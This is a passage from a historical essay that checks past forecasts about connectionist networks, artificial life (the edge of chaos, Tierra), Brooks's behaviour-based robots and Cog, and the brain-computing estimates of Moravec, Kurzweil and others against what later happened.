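McClelland and colleagues expected the rules and scripts of older theories to be "approximate descriptions of emergent properties" of such networks. A script is a stored outline of a familiar situation, such as a birthday party or a restaurant meal. People can picture a child's birthday party in a restaurant without having a script for the combination, and they don't expect a game of pin the tail on the donkey there. Programs built on scripts had great trouble combining them this way, and McClelland and colleagues hoped networks would do it naturally.

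This was a specified appeal, but it gave no date and no estimate of the network size required. It was also mainly a theory of human thought. McClelland and colleagues said that the development of their models was "still in its infancy" and that the models captured only simplified versions of what people do.

### The past tense

In one chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland tested the claim about rules. Their model learned to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. It had no hidden units, only trained connections from one set of sound features to another, so it was closer to a 1960s perceptron than to the XOR network. After training on 420 verbs, it had learned both regular and irregular forms, and it produced plausible past tenses for many of the 86 new verbs they tested it on. Like children, it went through a stage of making errors such as "bringed" on verbs it had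 previously got right. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child could learn the past tense without working out any rules.

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long reply, *On Language and Connectionism*. They admired the model for making precise predictions, which they thought most theories of language learning failed to do, and then listed its faults. Some came from its representation of words as unordered collections of overlapping triples of sounds. In the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain exactly the same triples, so the model could not tell them apart. Because it used only sounds, it also had to give "brake" and "break" the same past tense.

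The model also did poorly on some ordinary verbs, producing "membled" for "mailed" and no answer for "jump". Pinker and Prince further objected that the childlike errors were a product of the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then added 410 others, mostly regular, all at once, a more abrupt change than occurs in children's vocabularies.

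These criticisms were correct about the 1986 model, but they did not rule out better ones. Pinker and Prince themselves wrote in a letter that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the past tense in principle. McClelland replied in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science* (2009) that the sound triples were a convenience and not part of the theory, and that later networks avoided many of the faults because they used a different representation and included information about meaning.

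In a similar dispute about reading aloud, critics correctly identified a model's failure but misidentified its cause. In 1989 McClelland and Mark Seidenberg published a network that could pronounce both regular and exceptional words. It pronounced some invented words according to simple rules only about 60 per cent of the time, whereas people did so about 95 per cent of the time. Critics argued that no single procedure could handle both exceptions and invented words. By 1996, a very similar network with a better coding of letters and sounds handled both at human levels.

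Modern networks can learn to form the past tense without anyone writing in a rule. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained one that reads and writes words as sequences, and it formed the past tense of nearly all regular verbs correctly, including new ones. The following year, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks were less good at matching people's judgements about invented verbs. Researchers still dispute whether people form past tenses the same way.

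### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. If thoughts are built from reusable parts according to rules, systematicity follows, because the same parts and rule produce both thoughts. But someone could build a network that represents the first thought and not the second. They concluded that connectionists either cannot explain why human thought is systematic or must build a network that manipulates symbols by rules, in which case the rules explain the systematicity.

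The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can have reusable parts without having a unit for each. It can represent "John" as one list of numbers and the role of lover as another, and combine them by multiplying every number in the first by every number in the second. It can combine the same list for John with the role of the loved one. Chalmers went further in 1990 by training a network to turn compressed forms of active sentences into compressed forms of passive ones without first extracting the words.

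Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that a network that *can* be systematic does not explain why people *must* be. This is a reasonable demand of a theory of the mind, but it is much less relevant to predicting what machines will do, since a machine that happens to be systematic is as useful as one that has to be.

Others questioned whether people are as systematic as the argument assumes. McClelland points to the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people do badly, but performance depends heavily on the rule's content and can change when the rule concerns sealed envelopes and postage, even though the logic is the same. If thought worked purely by applying rules to structure, the subject matter should not make so much difference.

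Later experiments partly supported both sides. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice". Networks that had learned "jump" only by itself almost always failed at "jump twice", much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected, so the architecture did not guarantee systematicity. In 2023 the same researchers showed that training could produce it. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, and the network combined new words about as well as people did.

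### Papert's demand for scaling evidence

By 1988, Papert had spent two decades being blamed for the decline of neural networks. In *One AI or Many?* (Papert 1988), he compared the usual story to Snow White, with neural networks as Snow White and himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He did not accept that role, but he was not impressed by the revival of neural networks either.

Papert's main example was the XOR network, which took 558 passes through four patterns, or 2,232 training repetitions, to learn. He asked whether one should be more impressed that the machine had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He suspected that the slowness had a general cause. XOR combines two tasks, outputting yes for 1-0 and for 0-1, and each is much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that in perceptrons a combined task can be harder than either part by an arbitrarily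 large factor. Connectionists assumed that the new networks were free of this problem, but Papert thought they should have to demonstrate it.

He also rejected the idea that faster computers explained the revival. He wrote that the influential demonstrations all ran on small machines and could have been done in 1970 "with ease". They were toy-sized, and no theory showed that performance would hold up on problems of realistic size. He compared networks to brute-force search programs and warned that they "scale very badly".

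A rough count supports his claim about the computers in the case of XOR. At about 100 arithmetic operations per repetition, the whole run needs about 220,000 operations. By McClelland's figures, Rosenblatt's IBM 704 could have done that in about a minute. McClelland also remembers hearing that Rumelhart's first attempt at XOR ran for several hours on a desktop computer without success, and that Rumelhart dropped the method for a year or so before trying again on a faster one. If so, the failure probably had more to do with unsuitable settings or slow software than with the computer's arithmetic speed.

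The figure of 2,232 is weaker evidence because it came from one run. In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning* (1988), Tesauro and Janssens searched for the best settings and reduced the average for XOR to about 95 presentations, although they used more hidden units and a kind of average that favours fast runs.

But Papert was right to demand evidence about scaling, because results on a small task don't show whether a method scales well. If one method needs 6 × 4ⁿ presentations for a task with n inputs and another needs 24 × n², both need 96 presentations when there are two inputs. With 20 inputs, the first needs 6.6 trillion and the second needs 9,600.

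Tesauro and Janssens made this kind of measurement using parity, the extension of XOR to more inputs, in which the answer is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. The average training time rose from 95 presentations with two inputs to 1,200 with four, 20,000 with six and roughly 500,000 with eight, which is close to the 4ⁿ curve. They concluded that earlier projections for backpropagation had been too optimistic and that it should be used only for problems where a few inputs at a time give some information about the answer.

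This qualification explains why Papert's forecast about networks in general failed. In parity, knowing all the inputs but one reveals nothing about the answer, so a network that has learned to use only some of them does no better than guessing. In most tasks that people care about, partial information helps. A few strokes of a handwritten 7 already make it unlikely to be a 3, and a network that learns to use them has made progress it can build on. Parity with many inputs is still hard to learn by this kind of training, but it was a poor model of reading or playing games.

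Contrary evidence appeared quickly, some of it from Tesauro. In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a network on positions that a human expert had rated, and it reached an intermediate-to-advanced level. In the 1990s, Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. Backgammon has so many positions that a network can see only a tiny fraction of them. These results did not show how performance would change with size, which researchers did not measure systematically until the scaling laws of the late 2010s.

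### Computing power or new ideas

McClelland returned to the question of scale in 2009. He expected computers to become a thousand times faster within about 20 years, but argued that this would not profoundly affect cognitive science without new conceptual frameworks. He pointed out that backpropagation had needed both. Faster machines made it practical, but researchers also had to give up the on-off unit and stop worrying about whether real neurons could learn that way.

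At the time, he could still write that no machine came close to people at recognising objects in pictures or understanding simple sentences. Three years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the main image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. They had trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using graphics processors.

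The 1980s method had first needed some changes. The sensitivity of a smooth unit, output × (1 − output), is never more than 0.25, so the error signal shrinks to a quarter of its size or less at each layer unless large weights make up for it. With weights of about 1, less than a millionth of the signal is left after ten layers, so the early layers hardly learn. The 2012 network used units whose sensitivity is 1 whenever they are on. This was an important idea but hardly a new conceptual framework, so McClelland's condition looks too strict for artificial intelligence in general. However, he was writing about cognitive science, and his 20 years run until 2029, so his own claim can't be judged yet.

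### Scoring the connectionists and their critics

The connectionists were right that networks with hidden layers could learn useful features nobody had specified, and the ZIP code readers confirmed it within a few years. They were also right that networks could come to recognise objects and use language without hand-written rules, but this took until about 2012 for objects and 2020 for fluent language, 26 and 34 years after the 1986 volumes. They set no deadline, so the prediction is hard to call late, but they also deserve less credit than if they had set one. Their claim that human thought works this way remains unsettled.

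Among the critics, Pinker and Prince were right about the model they examined. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is too vague to score as a forecast about machines, because its defenders can always say that a systematic network has implemented rules. Papert also predicted that connectionism would matter less for its ideas than for drawing attention to the problems it avoided. That was wrong, since backpropagation now trains nearly every large model.

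Neither side offered many numbers. Hopfield gave a storage capacity for his network, Chauvin gave a curve for XOR, and Tesauro and Janssens gave the rate at which training time grew for parity. None of them estimated how many units or examples a network would need to hold a conversation, so in 2000 a connectionist who expected such a network within five years could cite the same experiments as a critic who expected none within fifty.

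## Artificial life and behaviour-based robots, 1986–2005

Connectionists trained networks towards answers they already knew, whereas researchers in the new field of artificial life hoped, in the late 1980s, that simple parts would produce interesting behaviour just by interacting. At the field's first workshop, held at Los Alamos in September 1987, the programmer Craig Reynolds showed a film of a simulated flock of birdlike "boids". Each boid followed a few rules, such as avoiding obstacles and staying close to its neighbours without hitting them. Reynolds wrote no rule for the flock as a whole, yet the boids flew together and split up to pass a pillar. In one run, without anyone having planned it, a boid hit the pillar, fluttered for a moment and then struggled to catch up with the others.

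The computer scientist Christopher Langton, who organised the workshop, concluded that lifelike behaviour should be produced from the bottom up, with rules for the individual parts but none for the whole. He also predicted that people would be able to create life by the end of the century. Some researchers expected intelligence to emerge in the same way, an idea recently revived in work on groups of language-model agents. Whether intelligence could emerge this way depended on what happened when the systems grew larger or ran for longer.

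### Langton's edge of chaos

A cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update together at every step, and a fixed table gives each cell's next state from its own present state and those of its neighbours. With eight states and a neighbourhood of five cells, including the cell itself, a table has 32,768 entries, and the number of possible tables is roughly a 1 followed by 30,000 zeros.

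Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, looked for the tables that would let an automaton compute. He sorted them by a single number, λ (lambda). One state counts as "quiescent", and λ is the fraction of table entries that lead to any other state:

λ = (T − n) / T

Here T is the number of entries and n is the number that lead to the quiescent state. In the Game of Life, a cell and its eight neighbours can be in 512 arrangements, and 140 of them make the cell alive at the next step. If "dead" is the quiescent state, λ is 140/512, or about 0.27.

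Langton ran automata with 128 cells in a ring and gradually raised λ. At 0.2 they settled into fixed or repeating patterns within about 10 steps. They took about 60 steps to settle at 0.4 and almost 1,000 at 0.45, and around 0.5 they could take arbitrarily long. Above that, their behaviour became apparently random, and did so sooner as λ rose. Langton compared the change to a solid melting. The region between the settled and random behaviour became known as the edge of chaos.

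Langton argued that computing requires a system to store information, move it around and let stored and moving information interact. In the ordered region, patterns freeze and information cannot travel, while in the chaotic region every small change spreads and soon dissolves into noise. Patterns both last and travel only near the transition between the two. He therefore proposed that computation may emerge spontaneously in physical systems near such a transition. He suggested that life began there and that humans are an example of what can emerge "given enough time".

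Langton described this as a conjecture. His appeal to emergence specified a mechanism and a transition he had measured. He measured how long automata took to settle and how closely their cells' states were related, but did not test how well any of them computed.

### Packard's experiment and the failed reproduction

The physicist Norman Packard had reported such a test in 1988. He used a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection, to evolve tables for a task in which the automaton starts with a random row of 0s and 1s. Every cell should end up as 1 if more than half the cells start as 1, and as 0 otherwise. This is hard because the answer depends on the whole row, while each cell responds only to itself and the three neighbours on either side.

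Packard started with random tables spread evenly over all values of λ. He scored each by the fraction of cells that ended in the correct state, discarded the worst, and replaced them by combining and randomly altering the survivors. He had estimated that the transitions to chaos in automata of this kind occur at λ values of about 0.25 and 0.80. After 100 generations, the tables had clustered around 0.24 and 0.83. Packard concluded that when a task requires complex computation, evolution tends to move towards the edge of chaos.

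Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, repeated Packard's experiment with rings of 149 cells. In each of 30 runs, they evolved 100 tables for 100 generations and tested every table on 300 starting rows per generation. Their tables gathered around 0.43 and 0.57. In a companion paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, they reported that about 66 per cent of Packard's final tables lay in the bands around the critical values, compared with only 5 of their own 3,000.

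They also explained why good tables for this task should have a λ near 0.5. The task treats 0s and 1s alike. If a table produces 0 more often than 1, then in some starting rows with a majority of 1s, the number of 1s will fall, perhaps to less than half. An automaton that normally gives the right answer will then go on to all 0s, which is wrong for the original row. The further λ is from 0.5, the more rows go wrong this way. The best table they knew of, which three other researchers had devised for a different purpose, has a λ of exactly 0.5 and scored about 0.98. None of the evolved tables scored above 0.95.

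Random change also tends to move tables toward a λ of 0.5. The tables Packard used have 128 entries, and there are about 16 million times as many such tables with a λ of 0.5 as with 0.25. When Mitchell and colleagues turned selection off and let the tables change at random, most had drifted to around 0.5 by the tenth generation.

They never found out why Packard's tables had not settled near 0.5, as theirs had. Adding a rule like his for keeping the population varied made no difference. They suspected other features of his algorithm, including a much higher mutation rate and regular injections of new random tables. The reproduction therefore does not fully explain Packard's data, though it gives good reason to reject his interpretation.

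The evolved automata did show emergent computation, since nobody had told them how to find a majority. Many did it by expanding any large block of 1s and otherwise turning everything to 0. But this method scaled badly, and on rings of 599 and 999 cells the evolved automata did significantly worse, while the hand-designed table did about as well as before. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, 1998) later described evolved automata with better methods, in which moving boundaries between regions carry information across the ring.

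If Langton's hypothesis means that any automaton performing a complex computation must have a λ near the critical value, it is wrong, because the best table for the majority task does not have one. If the hypothesis is about the average behaviour of automata at each λ, Mitchell and colleagues thought it was not yet precise enough to test. They stressed that they had not ruled out some other link between computation and the transition to chaos. Langton had warned that λ works poorly for automata with few states and small neighbourhoods, and he used tables with at least 1,024 entries. A defender could cite that warning to dismiss the failed reproduction, but would then have to dismiss Packard's result too.

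The idea persisted after its main evidence failed to hold up. *Computational capabilities at the edge of chaos for one dimensional system* (2019) reports that computing ability improves at the edge of chaos for some automata, but that λ does not show where this happens and that the improvement is not the one Packard described. *Reservoir Computing with Evolved Critical Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) cites Langton's 1990 article for the statement that criticality "is known to optimize" the storage and transmission of information. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) cites the 1993 reproduction as evidence that automata near the edge are better at complex tasks, which is the opposite of its conclusion.

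Zhang and colleagues trained small language models to predict the output of different automata, then tested the models on visual puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on complex patterns generally learned faster or did better than those trained on simple ones. The evidence that too much chaos is harmful is weaker and rests on a few chaotic automata whose models did badly. Even if it holds up, it shows what makes training data useful, not that an automaton at the edge of chaos becomes intelligent.

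### Tierra and the end of novelty

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning that it keeps producing new forms. He hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago.

Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Its organisms are programs that copy themselves. They take turns running, and when the memory is about 80 per cent full the system starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Copying introduces one random change for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray wrote only the first organism, which has 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much memory and copies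 itself there.

Tierran programs find pieces of code by searching the surrounding memory for a short pattern of markers. One random change could turn the marker for the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. However, Tierran programs can run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. If an 80-instruction program was close enough, the short one reproduced by running that program's copying routine. Ray called such programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour to run on his laptop.

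Programs of 79 instructions that resisted these parasites then evolved, as did parasites of 51 instructions that got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took over the processor time of parasites that tried to borrow their code, and used that time to copy themselves. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, programs of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheats of 27 instructions then exploited those programs. Ray had supplied the searching and the shared access to code but had not specified any of these ways of living, which are among the clearest cases of emergence in the record.

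Much of this evolution was towards shorter programs, which copy themselves faster. To see whether longer ones would evolve, Ray gave programs running time in proportion to their length, which removed the automatic penalty for being long. In runs of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, most programs stayed close to their original length until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed. They then jumped to lengths of between 400 and 800 instructions and stayed in that range. When Ray favoured long programs outright, program length in most runs levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, although one run produced programs of more than 23,000.

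Copying errors set one limit on program length. At one error per 1,000 instructions, a program of 80 instructions has a 92 per cent chance of copying itself perfectly, while one of 1,400 has only a 25 per cent chance. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, probably for this reason.

Length is also a poor measure of progress, since a program can grow by gaining useless instructions. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish (2002) measured the complexity of Tierran organisms directly. In a run where length brought no penalty, the programs got longer but no more complex.

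The most likely explanation is that Tierra had little left to reward once its programs, which competed for processor time and memory, had become efficient and evolved ways to exploit one another. An experiment with Avida, one of Tierra's successors, supports this. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues gave programs extra running time for performing logical operations. When they rewarded simple operations as well as the hardest one, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest. When they rewarded only the hardest, none of 50 did. Evolution built complex abilities out of simpler ones, but the researchers had chosen which abilities to reward, and there were only so many on their list.

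Ray later ran Tierra across a network of computers, hoping that a larger and more varied environment would keep evolution going, but no evolutionary explosion followed. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, a 2005 review, concludes that Tierra's creatures do not meet Ray's own definition of life because their evolution is not open-ended. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) still describes open-ended evolution as difficult to produce, and suggests that this difficulty points to profound gaps in our understanding of natural evolution.

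Ray had argued that evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity", because instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation. This resembles Rosenblatt's point that a large enough perceptron could duplicate any finite computing machine. Ray's argument shows that a suitable program exists, but not that evolution will find it in a reasonable time. As Tierra ran for longer, Ray's measurements mostly showed plateaus. He gave no date for any level of complexity, so his claim is too vague to score. Langton did give a date for the creation of life, and he was wrong by Ray's definition of life.

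### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted robots that could cope with the real world. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the usual design in the mid-1980s had separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. The first turned sensor readings into a model of the world, the second used the model to make a plan, and the third carried it out. Such robots were often slow, and a plan could be out of date before the robot had finished making it.

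Brooks replaced the sequence with layers, each a complete link from sensors to motors. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes a robot that wandered around a laboratory. Its lowest layer kept it from hitting things. The second made it wander by choosing a new direction from time to time, and the third made it explore by heading for distant places. A higher layer could replace a lower layer's signals with its own, but the lower layer kept running. If someone stepped in front of the robot while it was exploring, the lowest layer still turned it away, and no part of the system had to revise a plan.

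Brooks listed eight levels of competence that such layers might reach:

1. Avoid contact with objects.
2. Wander without hitting things.
3. Explore.
4. Build a map and plan routes.
5. Notice changes in the surroundings.
6. Reason about the world and perform tasks.
7. Make and carry out plans to change the world.
8. Reason about how objects behave, and modify plans accordingly.

The lower levels worked. In 1989 Brooks described Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram. Its controller was a network of 57 very simple machines, most of them in six identical groups, one for each leg. Genghis scrambled over rough ground without a model of the terrain and followed people by sensing their heat. Another robot from the laboratory, Herbert, looked for empty drink cans in offices. Around 1990 Brooks's student Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that mapped a building by its landmarks and found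 routes through it. Toto took the approach to the fourth level.

Emergence was more limited in these robots than in Tierra. Nobody had specified how Genghis should cross a particular pile of books, so its path was emergent. But engineers had written each layer to produce a particular behaviour, such as approaching warm things. The robots did not gain abilities by running for longer. Engineers had to design each new layer and consider how it would affect the existing ones. The number of pairs of layers that might interfere with each other rises from 3 with three layers to 28 with eight.

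Brooks nevertheless expected the approach to lead to human-level intelligence. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he inferred from the history of life that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to the world. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, so it took some 87 per cent of the history of life to reach insects. Humans came very late, and writing even later.

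This was an extrapolation from evolutionary timescales, with no measurement of how robots improved as engineers added layers. Evolution was not directed at producing reasoning, so the long wait before reasoning appeared, and the short time it then took, are weak evidence of how hard it is to build. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no concepts, but argued that there was a limit to what a creature could do without them.

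### Cog

In 1993 Brooks moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid. He and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein planned a robot called Cog, with a head, arms and torso, that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience and taking on increasingly abstract tasks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who joined the project, expected Cog to go through a kind of artificial infancy, starting with some built-in tendencies, such as an interest in faces, and learning much of the rest by interacting with people and objects.

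Over the next ten years, Cog learned to reach for things it could see. Its builders also got it to turn a crank, play with a Slinky, follow a person's gaze and poke objects to find out how they moved. These were achievements in robotics, but the team developed most of them as separate projects, and they did not combine into an infant-like development that led to language or abstract thought. Work on Cog stopped in about 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

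The plan included no test for "think", so that part is too vague to score. The expectation that bodily skills would lead Cog to increasingly abstract tasks was wrong. The evidence also counts against Brooks's broader claim that reasoning and language would be fairly easy once machines could move and perceive. Models without bodies produced fluent language around 2020, before any robot could reliably tidy an ordinary house.

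The lower layers were more successful. In 1990 Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002. Early models cleaned a room without a map by combining simple behaviours such as spiralling, following walls and turning away from obstacles. The Roomba gained a mapping system in 2015. Other engineers kept the fast reactions at the bottom and added planning back above them. In a typical three-layer design, one layer reacts to the sensors, a second chooses which behaviour to run next, and a third does the slower planning.

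### Understanding life or forecasting AI?

Researchers in artificial life could reply that these verdicts miss the purpose of their work. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, Ray defines the field as an attempt to understand biology by building biological phenomena out of artificial parts. On this view, Tierra was an experiment in evolution and did not need to become intelligent to succeed.

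In one of Ray's experiments, 20 sizes of self-copying program competed with mutation switched off, and only the eight smallest survived. When he added a single type of parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, were left after a similar time. Ecologists had seen predators and parasites preserve diversity in nature, but they could not restart a forest or a shoreline from the same state with one species added.

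The reply is fair to these experiments but less convincing for the forecasts that came with them. Ray's essay includes a section headed "Natural Artificial Intelligence", Langton extended his conjecture to human beings, and Brooks was working in an artificial intelligence laboratory. An experiment can teach biologists something even if the system stops improving after an hour, but a forecast that the system will lead to intelligence depends on continued improvement.

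A similar defence applies to Cog, since Brooks and Stein presented it partly as a way to understand human cognition. Brian Scassellati drew on theories of how infants develop the ability to follow a person's gaze when he worked on the same ability in Cog. He later used social robots in autism research.

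## Forecasts from computing power and brain size, 1988–2020

Unlike Ray and Brooks, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec tried to estimate how much computing human-level intelligence would take. He began in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. He thought researchers mainly needed faster computers. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that researchers needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

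Moravec estimated how many instructions per second would match a human brain, then extended the trend in computer prices to predict when a cheap machine could perform that many. He appealed to emergence in his assumption that once researchers had such machines, they would find programs to match, mostly by letting the machines learn.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because its function was well understood and vision programs already did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports edges or motion in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such report, so matching the retina takes

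1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's figure by that ratio gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last multiplication is the weakest part because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much work per cubic centimetre as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons instead, using the article's own counts of 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, gives a total of only 10¹². Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

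Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He reckoned that Deep Blue played chess with the power of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and that it was roughly as good as Garry Kasparov. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so if his brain estimate had been ten times higher, he could have supposed an efficiency of one three-hundredth and found the same agreement.

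Moravec had some evidence that learning would supply the programs. The human genome holds a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so he inferred that learning shapes most of the brain. Software also seemed to be moving toward learning. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. When computers became about ten times faster, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

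He also attributed the slow progress so far to weak computers. From 1960 to 1990, the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second, which he equated with the computing power of an insect. Their speed didn't rise because laboratories used falling prices to buy cheaper machines for more people.

### What happened to Moravec's dates

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimates had changed. The table combines that account with figures from his 1988 book *Mind Children* and the 1998 article.

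| Forecast made | Instructions per second to match a brain | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984, if governments made an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000, if they spent as much as on weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer, then a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
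| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer | Before 2030 |

The first two forecasts depended on projects that never happened. The later ones predicted hardware well. Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and, by 2004, had measured their speed at over 10¹³ operations per second, well before the 2010 deadline. By 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do about 8 × 10¹³ simple arithmetic operations per second. These operations are less flexible than the instructions Moravec counted, but hardware seems close to meeting his 1998 target on time.

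If intelligence followed as soon as any computer matched the brain's speed, then by the 1988 estimate it should have arrived by 2004, but the Macintoshes at Virginia Tech were not intelligent. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, treats Moravec as having forecast human-level AI for about 2010. This seems unfair, since *Mind Children* gave 2010 as a date for the supercomputer and put human equivalence about 40 years away. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

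### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He nevertheless expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2019. He expected the software to take longer, partly because he thought engineers would learn from detailed scans of the brain. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a person.

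The hardware forecast was wrong. In 2019 a graphics card costing about $1,000 did roughly 10¹³ operations per second, less than a thousandth of the forecast figure. The forecast date for a machine to pass the Turing test has not yet arrived.

The book also contained predictions for 2009, which *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) divided into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 judgements, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They judged 27 per cent true, 15 per cent weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. The paper called the combined success rate of 42 per cent impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had scored his predictions 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

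Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Volunteers assessed 105 of them, and more than half of their verdicts were "false" outright. Many of the predictions concerned how people would use computers, such as through virtual reality, so these scores are only indirect evidence about his forecast for 2029.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested Kurzweil's reasoning by asking whether it would have held if history had gone slightly differently. His "Law of Accelerating Returns" was supposed to govern the pace of both biological evolution and technology. They thought the law was almost certainly wrong, because a few meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years. The growth of computing power passed the test much more easily, because it is hard to imagine the last fifty years of technology without it. They advised giving more weight to Kurzweil's model of computing trends than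 to his personal judgement.

### Networks that wake up and brains built to size

Other forecasters gave a date or a number of neurons but said little about how intelligence would follow. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. One route he listed was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up".

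When Vinge suggested that a large computer network might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, the internet connected about two million computers. It has since grown to thousands of times that size without this happening. But Vinge never said how large a network would have to be or what would cause the change, so his suggestion is too vague to score. His range of dates for superhuman intelligence by any route runs until 2030.

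Hugo de Garis, who worked at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, announced in the 1990s that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He planned to use a genetic algorithm to evolve small networks, each for a task that a person had chosen, and then have people connect tens of thousands of them. An American company built special hardware that could evolve a network of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second. The hardware was designed to hold about 75 million neurons, and it never controlled the robot kitten de Garis intended it to run. ATR's support ended around 2000, and the Belgian laboratory he joined next went bankrupt in 2001.

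De Garis was wrong about the size and the date. Reaching a billion neurons would probably not have saved the project, because someone still had to decide what tens of thousands of networks should do and how they should work together, and evolving each network faster did not solve that problem.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in 2009 that simulating a human brain was possible within ten years, and that if the work succeeded he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. His forecast was wrong. In 2015 his Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and produced brain atlases and computing tools, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

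Markram's plan was much more specific than Vinge's suggestion. It described how to reconstruct neurons and their connections from laboratory measurements, but gave far less detail about how a simulated brain would learn anything worth communicating.

### Does Yudkowsky's argument apply to trends?

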